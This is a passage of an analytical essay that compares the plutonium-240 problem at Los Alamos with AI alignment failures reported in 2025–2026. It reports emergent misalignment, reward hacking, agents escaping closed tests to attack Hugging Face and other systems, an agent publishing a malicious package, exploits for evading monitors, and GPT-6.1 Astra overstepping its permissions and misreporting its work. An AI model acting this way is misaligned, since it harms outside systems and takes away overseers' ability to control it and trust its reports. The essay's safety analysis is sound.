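*Re-Emergent Misalignment* explains the effect as narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's researchers found the effect in models that had never had safety training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they identified a "toxic persona" feature, a recognizable pattern in a model's internal activity. Strengthening it made models misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They also produced the effect by training models on wrong answers in many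 other subjects, and through reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever earns a model a high score on a task.

Work in 2026 traced these features to the text that models learn from before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering also returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment. The group searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that researchers can extract the relevant structure before training a misaligned model.

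If that holds up, the fault resembles plutonium-240 in that it is already in the material, where researchers can measure it. OpenAI's researchers found that they could sometimes use the toxic persona feature to predict that a training procedure would cause misalignment before any appeared in the model's answers. But they already knew what to look for, because Betley and colleagues had seen the bad answers earlier.

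The misalignment also looked easy to fix at first. OpenAI's researchers reversed it by fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) then reported that common interventions can hide the fault, so that a model behaves well until a cue in the conversation brings the bad behaviour back. A developer could therefore see good answers in ordinary tests and wrongly conclude that the problem had gone. Los Alamos did not face this uncertainty, because it knew that plutonium-240 was still in the metal.

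### Cheating during training

Developers can leave insecure code out of their training examples, but removing every chance to cheat is harder. Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to win a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers.

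By the spring Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, faster than it could check them. It froze changes to the environments for about a month from April and flagged more than a tenth of those in use for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. The company admits that some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

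To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. The resulting model broke out of a simulated test environment, attacked simulated outside systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

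This is good evidence that heavy exposure to cheating can cause severe misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which flawed environments are a minority. Anthropic has one model with heavy exposure and several with a small, unknown amount, but it lacks a law connecting them like the one the physicists had for plutonium-240.

### AI agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be closed. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little human help. They escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in to 11 to 13 July and OpenAI's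 detection of suspicious activity in its own systems to 19 July. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

Anthropic then searched its own records. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the company began this review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that the earliest incident it found had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August Anthropic found another incident, from January. In total, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents, in which four different models had reached real systems belonging to other organizations.

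In every case a contractor's environment was open to the internet by mistake, although the model's instructions said it had no access. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation and now thinks the models tended to read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and were reckless in pursuing the task.

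In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic edited what the model could see at points in the record and re-ran it from there. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, that model went ahead much less often.

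Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults in earlier models and had described them publicly. Its position was a little like that of the physicists who suspected plutonium-240 in 1943 but had no figures. Anthropic's audits before release did not show how severe the faults could be, because it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signals about whether it was real. Segrè's group found its problem in a counting chamber a year before anyone exploded a plutonium bomb, whereas the AI companies found theirs after the damage had reached other people.

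Both companies then stopped some of their work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored work. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), with some smaller experiments still on hold. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and kept its riskier training environments off for several weeks.

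Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. This resembles Oppenheimer's reorganization, but it happened in the spring, when the company was worried about attackers and its own growing use of agents. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. Anthropic says it overlooked tests run by outside contractors during this effort, and the incidents happened in those tests.

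### Whether the agents now stay inside

OpenAI's evidence of improvement is a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models very hard hacking problems and left open a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model run without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, never did.

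Other evidence points the opposite way. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model could pass many of OpenAI's published tests without being better aligned. According to Transformer, Astra is remarkably good at recognizing a test, so a perfect score may measure only how it behaves when it detects one. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

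Anthropic reported worse results for its newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that better training environments explain part of the improvement, but it found no single root cause. It is also unsure how well the simulation predicts the models' behaviour on real systems.

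So developers still have to rely heavily on containment, which has had mixed results. On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents attack its defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed on 1 October. It said it had found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors.

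The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found an exploit in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

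Remedies can also cause new faults. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, the company thinks, but isn't certain, that the cause may be training meant to make models resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the material a model reads.

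### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found its next fault by testing a model before release. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan in late September. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users about its work.

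The model was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, an improvement customers would notice. Mint describes OpenAI as having to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably stays within its permissions. Los Alamos faced no such choice with Thin Man, since a faster gun would only have reduced the risk of predetonation. If the same training produces both persistence and overreach, then making the model more persistent also makes it more likely to exceed its permissions.

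OpenAI could fall back on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, so it lost an upgrade but still had a product. Of the recent cases, this fallback is the closest to the uranium gun, though the evidence that GPT-6 Astra is itself well aligned is open to dispute.

The replacement came seven weeks later, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an issue of his AI newsletter. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the models are getting harder to judge and the tests more misleading.

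That may be too pessimistic about the scores, but the reporting problem deserves attention. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because the model did not tell users accurately what it had done, and the model it released instead is worse than GPT-6 Astra at a closely related task. OpenAI had a model that met its release standard within seven weeks, but it apparently did not have time to remove the fault.

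### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

The best evidence that such faults can be reduced with effort is Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, published in August 2026. The company had its Claude models work on ten known failures, one at a time. The failures included deception, privacy violations, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on another model, looked at the results and tried again.

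Anthropic scored each method by how much of the "safety gap" it closed, meaning the distance between the model's starting score and a perfect one. A model that rose from 40 to 91 out of 100 would have closed 85 per cent of its gap. Claude's methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those it had practised on. Anthropic rejected any method that damaged the general abilities it was checking.

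On deception, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on average in a small open model, compared with 20 per cent for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. This comparison favours Claude because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run. Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

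A second experiment was closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its best method needed just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. So a weaker model nearly matched the company's full procedure on these tests, though neither closed the gap completely.

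Anthropic had another Claude model read about 1,600 transcripts from the automated researchers, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. The company is "cautiously optimistic" that this caught most of the cheating, because the researchers' misbehaviour still tends to show in their written reasoning. It doubts that the same will be true of future models.

People had already identified all ten failures and built tests for them, which limits what the result implies about surprises. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a test, and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. In the July incidents, Anthropic had no test that would have shown the fault, so an automated researcher would have had nothing to measure and could not have started. Once Anthropic had built its replication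 of the Mythos 5 exercise, the problem became much more like the ten in the experiment.

Work on implosion similarly sped up once Los Alamos could photograph and time a collapse. If automated research works as well as these results suggest, it could shorten the work that comes after a good measurement exists, but nobody has shown that it shortens the work of developing one.

### A deadline that can move

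Japan's surrender set the time limit for developing the implosion bomb, and nobody at Los Alamos could postpone it. AI companies choose their own release dates, and in 2026 showed that they could change them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's decision in August may have been the first time a leading company committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of its hacking abilities.

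But the delays were short. OpenAI's summer pause lasted two weeks for most of the training it affected, and its September pause lasted 11 days, for a total of 25 days. Implosion took 364 days from the meeting where Thin Man was abandoned to the Trinity test, so an alignment problem of similar difficulty would need a pause more than fourteen times as long as both of OpenAI's combined.

The companies also spent most of that time on monitoring and isolation. It was sensible to fix these first, and OpenAI also strengthened its alignment training. But a pause that ends once containment is stronger can end while the model is still trying to break out.

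In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Rai reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace and stronger safety measures. Anthropic had already distinguished between one company putting safety ahead of speed, as Anthropic says it did in 2026, and the whole field slowing down. Slowing the field requires governments and companies to coordinate in a way that outsiders can verify, and Anthropic wants a mechanism for this as soon as possible.

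Critics doubt the companies' sincerity. Hindustan Times writes that they routinely call for a slowdown but "never seem to follow through themselves". That is unfair to the pauses, through which OpenAI lost weeks of frontier training and a product launch, but it has some force against the companies' longer-term commitments. Axios notes that Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, and withdrew that promise in February 2026. By 19 November, when Anthropic was listing its shares, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reported recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each company can postpone its own deadline, but it loses customers if the others keep going.

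Paul Christiano, who argued in 2022 that people can learn a great deal before a critical try, now wants more time for that learning. In lectures from November, republished in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that developers cannot yet count on any of the proposed fixes, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the industry should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to slow down more sharply later.

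He treats the ability to stop as something developers must build in advance, much as the project built its uranium plants before it needed them. But the slowdown he wants depends on coordination that Anthropic says does not yet exist.

Governments and courts might also force the deadline to move. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested the claims, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A lawsuit would make incidents more expensive for the company that caused them, giving it some reason to take longer over safety, but would not directly affect competitors in other countries.

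The table compares the plutonium crisis with the recent cases. It groups cheating in training with the agents' incidents because Anthropic suspects that the cheating contributed to them.

| | Plutonium-240, 1944 | Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Agents leaving their tests, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers expected | A neutron background low enough for a gun | Insecure code and otherwise normal behaviour | Agents would stay inside closed tests | A model fit for release in October |
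| How they found out | Measurements of milligram samples, before any bomb existed | Questions unrelated to the training | Investigations after agents had reached outside systems | Internal tests before release |
| What else they could use | Implosion, still unproven, and the uranium gun | Other training data | Stronger isolation and monitoring | GPT-6 Astra, already on sale |
| Where effort went | Most of the laboratory moved to implosion | Research on causes and remedies | Security, monitoring and alignment training during pauses of days or weeks | A replacement model, released seven weeks later |
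| Whether they solved it | Yes, in a year | Partly, since remedies can hide the fault | No, since newer Claude models still misbehaved in about 30 per cent of simulations | Partly, since the replacement still leaves known obstacles out of its reports |
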